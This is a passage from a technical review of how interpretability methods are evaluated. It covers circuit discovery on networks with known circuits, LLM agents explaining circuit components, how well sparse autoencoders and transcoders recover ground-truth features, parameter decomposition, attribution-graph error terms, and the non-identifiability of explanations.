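They also trained one network with a known circuit for the Mary-and-John task, in the style of InterpBench. The table compares AUROC on this network with model distances for the two trained models on which they could run every method. Higher is better for AUROC, and lower is better for the distances.

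| Method | AUROC, known circuit | GPT-2 small, Mary-and-John | Qwen-2.5, Mary-and-John | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Edge attribution patching, mean | 0.78 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Edge attribution patching, optimal | 0.77 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
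| Integrated gradients, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Node patching, integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.40 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The rankings of the ten non-random methods by AUROC and by model distance agree only partly. The rank correlation is about 0.74 for Qwen on multiple choice and 0.62 for Qwen on the Mary-and-John task. For GPT-2 small it is −0.08, essentially no agreement, even though GPT-2 and the constructed network perform the same task.

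Exact edge patching ablates each edge separately and measures the real effect, which attribution patching only estimates. It found the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but had the lowest AUROC in the table. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They had to use fewer examples because the method is slow, and measuring edges one at a time can miss what happens when several are ablated together. But neither reason fully explains an AUROC well below 0.5. Reversing the method's ranking would raise it from 0.28 to 0.72, so the scores contain information about the circuit but tend to rank its edges below the others.

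The type of ablation also affects the two measures differently. In GPT-2 small, edge attribution patching had a much lower model distance with counterfactual ablation (0.03) than with mean ablation (0.28), but a slightly lower AUROC. Mueller and colleagues expected counterfactual ablation to do well on faithfulness because the faithfulness test also uses it. COAR had the same kind of advantage in its main test. Comparing attributions with known edges doesn't give this advantage as directly.

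Every score in the AUROC column comes from one network. Random scores had an AUROC of 0.44 on that network instead of the expected 0.5, so a gap of a few hundredths between two methods could easily be chance. Plain edge attribution patching did slightly better than integrated gradients over the inputs on this network, but far worse on the 16 networks in InterpBench. Results from one constructed network are therefore not enough to rank methods, even for other constructed networks.

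### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the same benchmark. Three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track, and the organisers tested them on private data with names and objects not in the public data.

One team averaged the edge scores from four existing methods. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, this raised the performance ratio to 2.43, compared with 1.85 for integrated gradients over the inputs. A second team recalculated the scores on resampled data, discarded edges whose scores kept changing sign, and adjusted the balance of positive and negative edges. This method produced some of the lowest model distances, including 0.01 for Qwen on the Mary-and-John task, but its distance for Llama on multiple choice was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain edge attribution patching.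 A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the Mary-and-John task, this method's model distance was 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the metric. In GPT-2 small, the averaging method had a ratio (average faithfulness) of 2.43 and a model distance of only 0.03. Circuits with an average faithfulness of 2.43 must have a model distance of at least 1.43, so the two scores come from different selections of edges. A method that leads on both has therefore not found one circuit that is best in both respects.

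None of the new submissions has an AUROC for the known circuit, so it is unclear whether the methods that improved faithfulness also find the true edges more often.

### Can language model agents explain a known circuit?

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, test the step after finding a circuit, working out what each component does. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, uses 84 InterpBench networks whose circuits contain 163 components in total. They traced each component back to the program its network implements and gave it a short description and one of five role labels. In the network that computes the fraction of "x", the MLP layer is an "indicator" because it marks each "x", and the head is an "aggregator" because it averages the marks.

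The agent receives the circuit and a few example inputs and outputs, but not the program. In HyVE, the paper's own system, a language model writes code to observe a component, proposes a role for it and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test fails, the model tries again, up to three times. It then labels each component and describes the whole task.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
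|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role labels correct | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component descriptions | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task descriptions correct | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code runs without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

Two language models scored each description, and the lower score counted. On a sample of 17 components, these scores agreed well with human ratings.

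The role labels are the easiest measure to do well on. "Mapper" is correct for 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always gave this answer would score 0.44. The descriptions are harder, and the best agent scored 0.59 out of 1 on them. The three strongest models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Failures more often came later, when a test covered only part of the proposal or the code crashed. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but barely half of its code ran.

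An agent can achieve high task accuracy without learning anything about the network's mechanism. On 31 of the tasks, the researchers also gave Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, the same information as HyVE but not its fixed procedure. Claude Code described the task correctly 77% of the time, as often as HyVE did. But it ran a causal intervention in only 15 cases, and in four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

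### Does success carry over to trained networks?

Critics of constructed benchmarks argue that researchers can't be sure which algorithm a network learned if they train it realistically, and that forcing it to learn a chosen algorithm may produce a network unlike any that ordinary training would. InterpBench's networks are also tiny, and each performs a single task, whereas a language model performs many tasks with the same components.

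A higher AUROC on small constructed networks is useful only if the method also works better on the networks people want to understand, but a developer could raise the score by adapting a method to quirks of the benchmark, such as very small gradients or heads that do nothing. Private test data keeps developers from tuning methods to particular prompts, but not to the models and tasks, which are public.

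The best reply is that a sufficiently realistic network with a known circuit removes many doubts at once. With an ordinary network, an analyst has to check separately whether the ablation was suitable, whether backup components hid another component's effect, whether the metric measured the wrong thing and whether the reference circuit was complete. When the circuit is known, any of these problems can show up as missing or false edges. The network may still not be realistic enough, but researchers can work on that directly. Improving these networks is therefore worthwhile, though a method's score on them still needs further checks before it can be trusted.

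Tests on systems whose workings are known have exposed weak methods before. Neuroscientists applied standard methods from their field to a 6502 microprocessor, whose design is fully documented. The results looked plausible but did not show how the chip works.

Lindner and colleagues regard success on compiled networks as only "a minimum bar". Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results in the largest language models. The results for exact edge patching count against this stronger claim, because the method did worse than chance on a known circuit but found very faithful circuits in GPT-2 small. A method can also fail because of how researchers built the network, as the small gradients may illustrate. Failure on a constructed network is therefore a good reason to investigate a method, but does not always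 justify rejecting it.

Direct evidence on transfer is scarce. Khan and colleagues tested three of their agents on a circuit that adds three numbers, which earlier researchers had found in Llama-3-8B. Khan's team used their own interventions to work out the roles of the circuit's ten components, and three people rated the agents' descriptions.

| Agent | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong | Description quality on AgenticInterpBench |
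|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.59 |

Gemini had the best descriptions on the constructed networks, by a tiny margin, and by far the worst on the trained one. Ten components in one circuit are too few to rank the agents, and the reference roles are the researchers' conclusions rather than strict ground truth. Gemini's descriptions often treated a component as a cause of the answer because its output pointed towards the answer, even when ablating it had little effect. The Llama circuit contains redundant components of this kind, whereas InterpBench's circuits have two components on average and the later training procedure discourages backups.

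## Can learned features be wrong when they reconstruct the activation?

Heads and filters are parts of the network, but many researchers work with components they have to infer, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. They train a second, smaller network to rewrite each activation as a sum of learned vectors, and treat these vectors as the components. The main evidence for the vectors is that their sum matches the activation. This evidence has the same weakness as completeness, because many sets of vectors can produce the same sum.

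### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x and computes

z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_D d_D + b_dec

TopK keeps the K largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each dⱼ is a learned vector, and zⱼ is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training adjusts the weights to make ‖x − x̂‖² small. Some versions replace TopK with a threshold or a penalty on the size of z. D is usually many times the dimension of x, because researchers suspect that networks represent more features than they have dimensions and use only a few at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the approach builds directly on decades of work in sparse coding.

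A transcoder has the same form as an autoencoder, but it approximates the computation of an MLP layer instead of reconstructing a vector. It takes the layer's input and predicts the layer's output y, so training minimises ‖y − ŷ‖².

Sparsity can favour the wrong features, even though it is supposed to identify the true ones among all the vectors that would fit. Suppose that a network adds (1, 0) to an activation for any city and also adds (0, 1) for Paris. The activation is (1, 0) for Rome and (1, 1) for Paris. An autoencoder that learns the true vectors uses two features for Paris. One that learns (1, 0) and (1, 1) reconstructs each activation perfectly with one feature, so it is sparser. But its "city" feature is inactive for Paris, so an analyst would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent Paris as a city. Researchers call this feature absorption.

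### A language model with known neuron vectors

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a language model in which they could compare learned features with known vectors. It has five layers and learned from short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but allows only eight to be active at each word position. The layer's output is therefore exactly

y = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a₈v₈

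where the v's are the output vectors of the eight active neurons and the a's are their activations.

The researchers trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on the third MLP layer, each with 8,192 learned features and eight active at a time, so both could hold exactly the right set of vectors. The normalised squared error, where 0 is perfect, was 0.038 for the autoencoder and 0.01 for the transcoder.

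To compare the vectors, they took each true vector u_i, found the learned vector r_j that pointed most nearly in the same direction, and averaged the cosine similarities:

match = (1/N) Σ_i max_j cos(u_i, r_j)

The score was 0.465 for the autoencoder and 0.709 for the transcoder. Further experiments varied the number of active features and the sparsity rule. BatchTopK picks the largest values across a batch of inputs, so the number of active features can differ between inputs. A Matryoshka version must also reconstruct the activation from just the first part of its dictionary. The table gives averages over three runs.

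| Setting | Autoencoder error | Autoencoder match | Transcoder error | Transcoder match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4 active | 0.068 | 0.378 | 0.024 | 0.661 |
| TopK, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.464 | 0.009 | 0.709 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.025 | 0.469 | 0.007 | 0.720 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.045 | 0.411 | 0.010 | 0.701 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.053 | 0.365 | 0.036 | 0.559 |

Going from 8 to 16 active features cut the autoencoder's error by almost a third but hardly changed the match. The Matryoshka transcoder and the ordinary autoencoder had the same error, 0.036, but the transcoder's match was 0.559 and the autoencoder's was 0.464. Reconstruction error alone therefore does not determine how close the learned vectors are to the true ones.

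### What the match score can hide

Very different dictionaries could produce an average match of 0.709. Every learned vector could be a mixture of two neurons. For example, if the true vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the only learned vector mixes them equally, its cosine with each is 0.707. Alternatively, the dictionary could match some neurons perfectly and others hardly at all.

The mixture example also shows that one learned vector can be the best match for several true ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) avoids this by pairing each learned vector with a different true one. Chance alone also produces a score well above zero. With 8,192 random directions in this model's 256 dimensions, the best match for any given vector would have a cosine of about 0.24. The autoencoder's 0.465 is better than chance, but by less than a comparison with zero would suggest.

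For transcoders, the researchers also matched the input vectors that activate each neuron, with a score of 0.564. They matched input and output vectors separately, so a true neuron's best input match and best output match may belong to different learned features. Neither score therefore shows that the transcoder recovered whole neurons.

### Are the neurons the right reference?

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina give two reasons for using the neurons as ground truth. One is that the output is an exact sum of known vectors. But this is true of every MLP, including those whose neurons respond to many unrelated things. In a second experiment, the researchers trained an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer, and it did so with an error of 0.078. Each of its neurons drew mainly on about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This MLP's output is also an exact sum of neuron vectors,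 though few people would call its neurons the true features.

Their case has to depend more on their other reason, that the sparse neurons have clear meanings. A language model described each of 100 neurons from the text that activated it most, then used the description to guess which of 20 new examples would activate it. The guesses were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Small groups of neurons could also reproduce single predictions. For 15 of 16 prompts, at most 49 neurons, and typically 12, were enough to reach 95% of the right word's normal probability.

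However, the lead author had already shown that an autoencoder restricted to nearly random directions scores 0.88 on a similar test of descriptions, so a high score doesn't establish that a neuron is a natural unit. A concept may also be spread over several neurons that are active together. The neurons are the right reference for which vectors this layer added to the stream, but a less certain one for which concepts it represents.

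The comparison may also favour transcoders. The sparse layer has the same form as a transcoder, so a transcoder can copy it exactly. An autoencoder has to infer the eight active neurons from their sum, and its simple encoder may not be able to do this even with the right vectors in its dictionary. The researchers reply that the transcoder still did better when its sparsity rule differed from the layer's. This only partly answers the objection, because every version kept the same basic structure of input vectors, a cut-off and output vectors. The result is strong evidence that an autoencoder can fit well with the wrong vectors, but weaker evidence that transcoders find the right ones in ordinary models.

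### Synthetic features

Synthetic activations avoid the argument about neurons because the experimenter chooses the features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and sparsity. They measured the fit by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always predicting the average activation.

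When all the features were equally common, three of the four kinds explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The paper attributes this to TopK's strict limit on the number of active features for each input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

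In the second test, some features were thousands of times more common than others, which is closer to real data. The explained variance was about 71%. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Missing a rare feature adds little to the average error, so training does little to correct the omission.

An explained variance of 67% is not very good for noise-free data that the right dictionary could represent perfectly, and an analyst would have reason to be suspicious of it. These tests therefore do not show that a near-perfect fit can be equally misleading. The same team's comparison of the four kinds on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark is more informative, because the fits were higher and some of the kinds fitted almost equally well.

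| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Average best match |
|---|---|---|
| TopK, 20 active | 0.897 | 0.644 |
| BatchTopK, 100 active | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| JumpReLU, 100 active | 0.889 | 0.499 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed this benchmark to be more realistic. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at once. Some features tend to occur together, and others can be active only when a broader "parent" feature is, as "dog" would be for a dog breed. The autoencoders have only 4,096 learned features, because autoencoders trained on language models probably also have fewer features than the model does.

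In the researchers' experiments, matching pursuit, which chooses features one at a time and subtracts each from what remains, gave the best reconstruction but recovered the true features poorly. When the researchers packed the features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance rose while its match with the true features fell, because more overlap between the directions gave it more ways to fit an activation with the wrong vectors. Matryoshka autoencoders reconstructed activations poorly but recovered the true features best.

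The researchers also tested each learned feature as a detector of the true feature it matched best. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of true occurrences that the detector catches with the share of its detections that are right. The best autoencoders reached about 0.88. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974, so the information was present in the activations, but the autoencoders failed to separate it fully. Even a small dictionary could score perfectly if its 4,096 features were exact copies of true features, because the score covers only the learned features. But training for reconstruction favors mixing several true features into one learned feature when the dictionary is small.

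The number of active features also matters. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), the same two researchers used a toy model in which 11 features are active on average. An autoencoder set to 11 active features learned the true features exactly. When set to 5, it mixed correlated features, which affected every learned feature. When set to 18, it also learned mixtures but kept many correct features. Nobody knows the right number for a language model.

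### Random baselines on a real model

Without ground truth, researchers judge autoencoders on a real model by indirect measures. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues tested these measures by handicapping autoencoders on purpose. They trained three restricted versions on activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model:

- **Frozen decoder.** The vectors dⱼ stay at their random starting values, and only the encoder learns.
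- **Frozen encoder.** The directions that activate each feature stay random, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The vectors can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value.

The table shows results for BatchTopK with 160 active features. Probing measures how accurately a single learned feature detects a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing would score 0.5. The editing score is higher if editing the features changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without changing its other facts.

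| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Fully trained autoencoders usually beat the baselines, though often by little. In the researchers' significance tests, which cover two models and three layers, the fully trained autoencoders did better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. The researchers conclude that the baselines match fully trained autoencoders, but they take the best baseline separately for each measure, and no single baseline is close on all of them.

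The baselines are also not entirely random, since each one learns something. In the soft-frozen decoder, a vector must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with a random direction, but it can still reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any feature that training moves it towards. Raising the minimum to 0.95 reduces this to about 0.3. The tighter limit lowered the probing score only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681, so this freedom to learn explains only part of the result.

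The experiment shows that a probing score of 0.72 means little until the analyst knows that nearly random vectors can score 0.69. It does not show that trained features are meaningless, and the researchers say they are criticizing the evaluation, not autoencoders in general. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) includes the opposite control, a perfect "oracle" with the true synthetic vectors and activations, alongside autoencoders with random weights or shuffled vectors. A measure of feature recovery should rank the oracle first and the damaged versions last.

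### Splitting the weights instead

Parameter decomposition divides the network's weights, which are the same for every input, instead of its activations. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced the approach in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. If θ is the full set of weights, they look for components such that

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_P

Each component has the same shape as the whole network and can span several layers. Again, more than one split gives the same sum, so the method adds two requirements. A few components should be enough to reproduce the network's output on any one input, and each component should be simple, roughly meaning that its matrices have low rank.

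A tiny network shows why both are necessary. It doubles its first input and triples its second, so its weight matrix is diagonal with entries 2 and 3.

| Two components (diagonal entries) | Components needed if only the first input is active | Highest rank |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) and (0, 3) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1.5) and (1, 1.5) | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 3) and (0, 0) | 1 | 2 |

All three splits have the right sum. The second uses too many components. The third uses few because it puts the whole network into one component, and only the preference for simplicity rules it out.

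Braun and colleagues tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms they considered known. One stores several input features in a smaller number of dimensions, and another computes 100 simple functions with 50 neurons. The method largely recovered one component per feature or function, even when the computation was spread over many neurons or two layers. But it took a lot of compute, was sensitive to its settings, and relied on gradients to estimate which components mattered.

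*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaces these estimates with an ablation test. It splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces and trains a function to predict how important each piece is for a given input. During training, it scales down the unimportant pieces by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. A piece counts as unimportant only if scaling it down by many different amounts, in many combinations with other pieces, barely changes the output. This is a much stricter test than a single ablation. The method recovered the known mechanisms more accurately than the earlier one and worked on slightly larger toy models.

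These successes show that the extra requirements can select the right split when the network meets them. The toy models meet them by design, because each input uses only a few features and each feature has a simple mechanism. A language model might have mechanisms that are complex or active on almost every input, and the same requirements would then favour a wrong split that still added up to the weights.

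### Attribution graphs and their error terms

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use learned features to trace how a language model reaches a particular answer. They train cross-layer transcoders, whose features each read from the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They then replace the MLP layers with these features to get a substitute model. For an 18-layer language model, the largest substitute chose the same next token as the original on only about half of a varied set of prompts.

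To explain one prompt, they make the substitute exact. They copy the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original model's run, and at each layer and word position they add an error term:

error = original MLP output − transcoder's output

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is, apart from constants, a sum of contributions from earlier features, word embeddings and error terms. These contributions are the edges of the attribution graph, and they add up exactly only because the error terms make up any difference. If the earlier features contribute 7 to a sum of 10, the errors contribute 3. If the transcoder had learned nothing, the features would contribute 0 and the errors 10, and the sum would still be exact.

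It therefore matters how much influence passes through the error terms. The graph does not trace where an error term comes from, so every path that reaches one stops there. Ameisen and colleagues score their graphs by the share of influence that avoids error terms. The substitute's performance without error terms is a rougher measure, and it suggests that they carry a lot of influence, since leaving them out changed the model's first choice on about half of the prompts.

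Even a graph with small errors could describe a route that the original model doesn't use. The researchers therefore test their graphs by adding or subtracting a feature's output vectors in the original model and checking whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. One prompt names the "National Digital Analytics Group" and begins its acronym with "N", and the model continues with "DAG". In the graph, features for the remaining words feed features that promote the matching letters, so suppressing the word features should weaken the letter features. The effects mostly agreed with the graph, but in a broader comparison the original and substitute models agreed less in layers further from the perturbation.

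This check is much stronger than the exact sum, because the error terms don't guarantee its result. But it tests the features the analyst chose, and it can need large interventions. In the companion study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their normal activation to get the expected effect. They suspected that their features captured only part of what the model represents. Such large changes may also push later layers into unusual states, as ablations can.

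### An exact account of the wrong model

If the analyst leaves out the error terms, the attributions describe the substitute. Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, work out what this does to the sum. They consider an autoencoder that replaces a network's activation at one layer with a reconstruction from learned concepts. The original layers then finish the computation. They prove that

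attribution error ≤ fidelity error + additivity error

The attribution error is the typical gap between the original's output and the sum of the scores and a baseline. The fidelity error is the typical gap between the original's output and the substitute's. The additivity error is the typical gap between the substitute's output and the same sum of scores and baseline.

If the output is a linear function of the concepts plus a constant, the additivity error is zero for three common ways of scoring concepts. The attributions are then complete for the substitute, but the substitute's full error relative to the original remains. For example, if the original outputs 10 and the substitute outputs 7, scores of 4 and 3 with a baseline of 0 add up to 7, which is 3 less than the original's output.

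Kůr and colleagues also show that the fidelity error is at most the reconstruction error times the steepest slope of the layers after the cut. If that slope is 20, a reconstruction error of 0.1 guarantees only that the outputs typically differ by at most 2. A small reconstruction error is therefore reassuring only if the later layers do not amplify it.

When the path is not linear, the two errors can partly cancel. Suppose the substitute still outputs 7, but its scores add up to 9. This total differs from the substitute's output by 2 and from the original's by only 1, so the attribution looks more accurate for the original network than for the one it was calculated from.

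## Can several incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

In statistics, a model is identifiable if data can determine a unique value for each of its parameters, given the model's assumptions. The two-branch carbon models are not identifiable unless modellers add restrictions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to explanations of a trained network, where an explanation is identifiable if no other meets the same fixed standards.

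An explanation here has two parts, a circuit and an algorithm, joined by a mapping from activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. Two explanations of the same behaviour are incompatible if their algorithms differ, or if the same algorithm is mapped to different parts of the network.

Researchers usually search for explanations in one of two orders. In a circuit-first search, they find components that reproduce the behaviour and then work out what each one computes. In an algorithm-first search, they write down a candidate algorithm and then look for its variables in the activations.

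### Two circuits in one small network

Suppose a network with four neurons computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. The network adds the outputs of its OR, "A only" and "B only" neurons, subtracts the output of its AND neuron, and outputs 1 if the result is above 0.5.

| A, B | OR | AND | A only | B only | OR − AND | A only + B only | Full sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
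| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An analyst who keeps only the OR and AND neurons gets every answer right and concludes that the network computes "at least one, but not both". Another who keeps only the other two neurons also gets every answer right, but concludes that it computes "A without B, or B without A". The two circuits share no neurons, and comparing their outputs cannot distinguish them.

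Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is a stricter test. The analyst makes the same kind of swap as in the training of InterpBench's networks, from a source input s into a run on a base input b, in both the network and the algorithm, and then compares the two answers:

IIA = (pairs b, s with the same answer after the swap) / (all pairs b, s)

The four inputs make 16 pairs of base and source. When the base is (1, 0) and the value of OR comes from (0, 0), the first algorithm outputs 0, but the network still outputs 1 because its "A only" neuron is on. The same mismatch occurs with the base (0, 1), so the IIA for OR is 14/16. For the second algorithm, swapping "A only" gives 13/16. Neither algorithm passes, because each leaves out neurons that act as a backup.

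However, a perfect IIA does not guarantee that a variable has a unique location. Take another XOR network with three neurons. P and Q both compute OR, R computes A + B, and the answer is 1 if P + Q − R is above 0.5. The candidate algorithm is again "OR but not AND", and R stands for AND, which is 1 when R is 2. The IIA is 1 for both OR and AND whether the analyst assigns OR to P or to Q.

Swapping both variables at once exposes the problem. If we start from the base (0, 0) and take P and R from (1, 0), the algorithm has OR on and AND off, so it answers 1, but the network computes 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. Assigning OR to P and Q together passes every joint swap. Méloux and colleagues calculate IIA for one variable at a time, so their version would accept all three assignments.

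### Counting every explanation

Méloux and colleagues trained an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, small enough that they could test every circuit. They ran each circuit with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 circuits made no errors. For each of these, they listed the ways to read its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total. Their algorithm-first search covered only two candidate algorithms but found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect IIA, not counting mappings contained in others.

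One circuit from a similar network shows where some of the ambiguity comes from. Its output neuron receives two signals, one that is 1 when the inputs are equal and another that is 0 only when both inputs are 1. The neuron could be computing "not the first" or "the second but not the first". These functions differ only when both signals are 0, which no input produces, so ordinary inputs can't distinguish them. An intervention could distinguish them by taking the first signal from the input (0, 1) and the second from (1, 1).

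Some of the counted explanations barely conflict. In the same network, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" and "not ((A and B) or not (A or B))" fit the same neurons and differ only in which activations the analyst labels 0 and 1. But the analyst could also assign "A or B" to either of two neurons, and those two explanations really do disagree about location, as in the choice between P and Q.

The researchers repeated the search on many networks and varied the conditions:

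- **Size.** As the number of neurons in each hidden layer rose from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.
- **Number of tasks.** Networks trained to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, but the decline stopped at about four gates.
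- **Noise.** Adding noise to the training inputs cut the average number of circuits from 52.3 to 28.6, but raised the average number of interpretations from 107,000 to 285,000.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers were small enough to search and contained 3,209 valid circuits. Each of these reproduces the network's answers when combined with the intact earlier layers.

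These tests were lenient because an XOR circuit has to get only four yes-or-no answers right. A circuit in a language model has to match the model on many prompts, often in its logits as well as its final answer, so fewer circuits should pass by accident. But a language model also contains far more candidate circuits. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show why it would.

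### Removing candidates with further tests

*Comparing Across Possible Worlds* is part of a series of experiments on an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each of two hidden layers. Several sets of neurons, or circuits, answered all four inputs correctly. The experimenters compared the circuits' logits with the full network's on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the training range, but still could not choose between the two leading candidates, circuits 34 and 44. Changing single neurons inside the circuits gave only slightly more support to circuit 34.

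Four patching tests gave a clearer result. Each runs the network on a clean input and a corrupted one, then inserts activations from one run into the other.

| Test | Input | Inserted activations | A good circuit's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Corrupted | Clean, inside the circuit | The clean answer returns |
| Necessity | Clean | Corrupted, inside the circuit | The clean answer disappears |
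| Circuit completeness | Corrupted | Clean, outside the circuit | The clean answer does not return |
| Independence | Clean | Corrupted, outside the circuit | The clean answer remains |

Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only circuit 34 had the highest score for both completeness and independence. This is probably because the sufficiency and necessity tests fix the activations of the circuit's own neurons, which hides any outside influence on them. In the completeness and independence tests, the circuit recomputes its activations while neurons outside it change, so any hidden dependence on those neurons can alter the answer.

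Several versions of number 34 kept the same neurons but different connections, and they all had the same scores. An analyst could therefore use the tests to identify which neurons matter with some confidence, at least in this one network, but not which connections between them matter.

### Aligning an algorithm with an untrained network

In larger networks, a variable may be spread over many neurons. A method called distributed alignment search therefore trains an alignment map, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. The researcher swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. Training adjusts the map until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The map is usually linear, specifically a rotation or reflection.

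Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect alignment exists between any algorithm for a task and any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as pieces of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
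- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network performs the task correctly.

Roughly, the second assumption means the map can identify the input from the activations, compute the algorithm's variables and store them in the new coordinates. The third means that, after a swap, the inverse map can output activations that make the network produce whatever answer the algorithm gives. The map can therefore implement the whole algorithm itself, even if the network works in a completely different way.

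The proof does not show that training can find such a map, or that the map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues tested this by using reversible neural networks as maps and measuring IIA on held-out examples.

The first task gives a network four short vectors and asks whether the first two and the last two are both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. With linear maps, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for an algorithm that calculates the two equalities separately fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network. With nonlinear maps, IIA was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent evidence about where the network keeps the information depended on the type of map. The most flexible map also reached over 80% IIA in a network with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%.

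The second task was the Mary-and-John task in Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second person named, and it outputs the other name. Nonlinear maps gave perfect IIA in untrained models of every size. They could also align the algorithm, less accurately, with the two smallest models after training, even though these models never learn the task.

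An untrained model has random weights, so it hasn't learned the algorithm. Its perfect score must depend on what the map learned from the map's own training examples. If a trained model gets a perfect score with an equally flexible map, that score is therefore no evidence that the model uses the algorithm.

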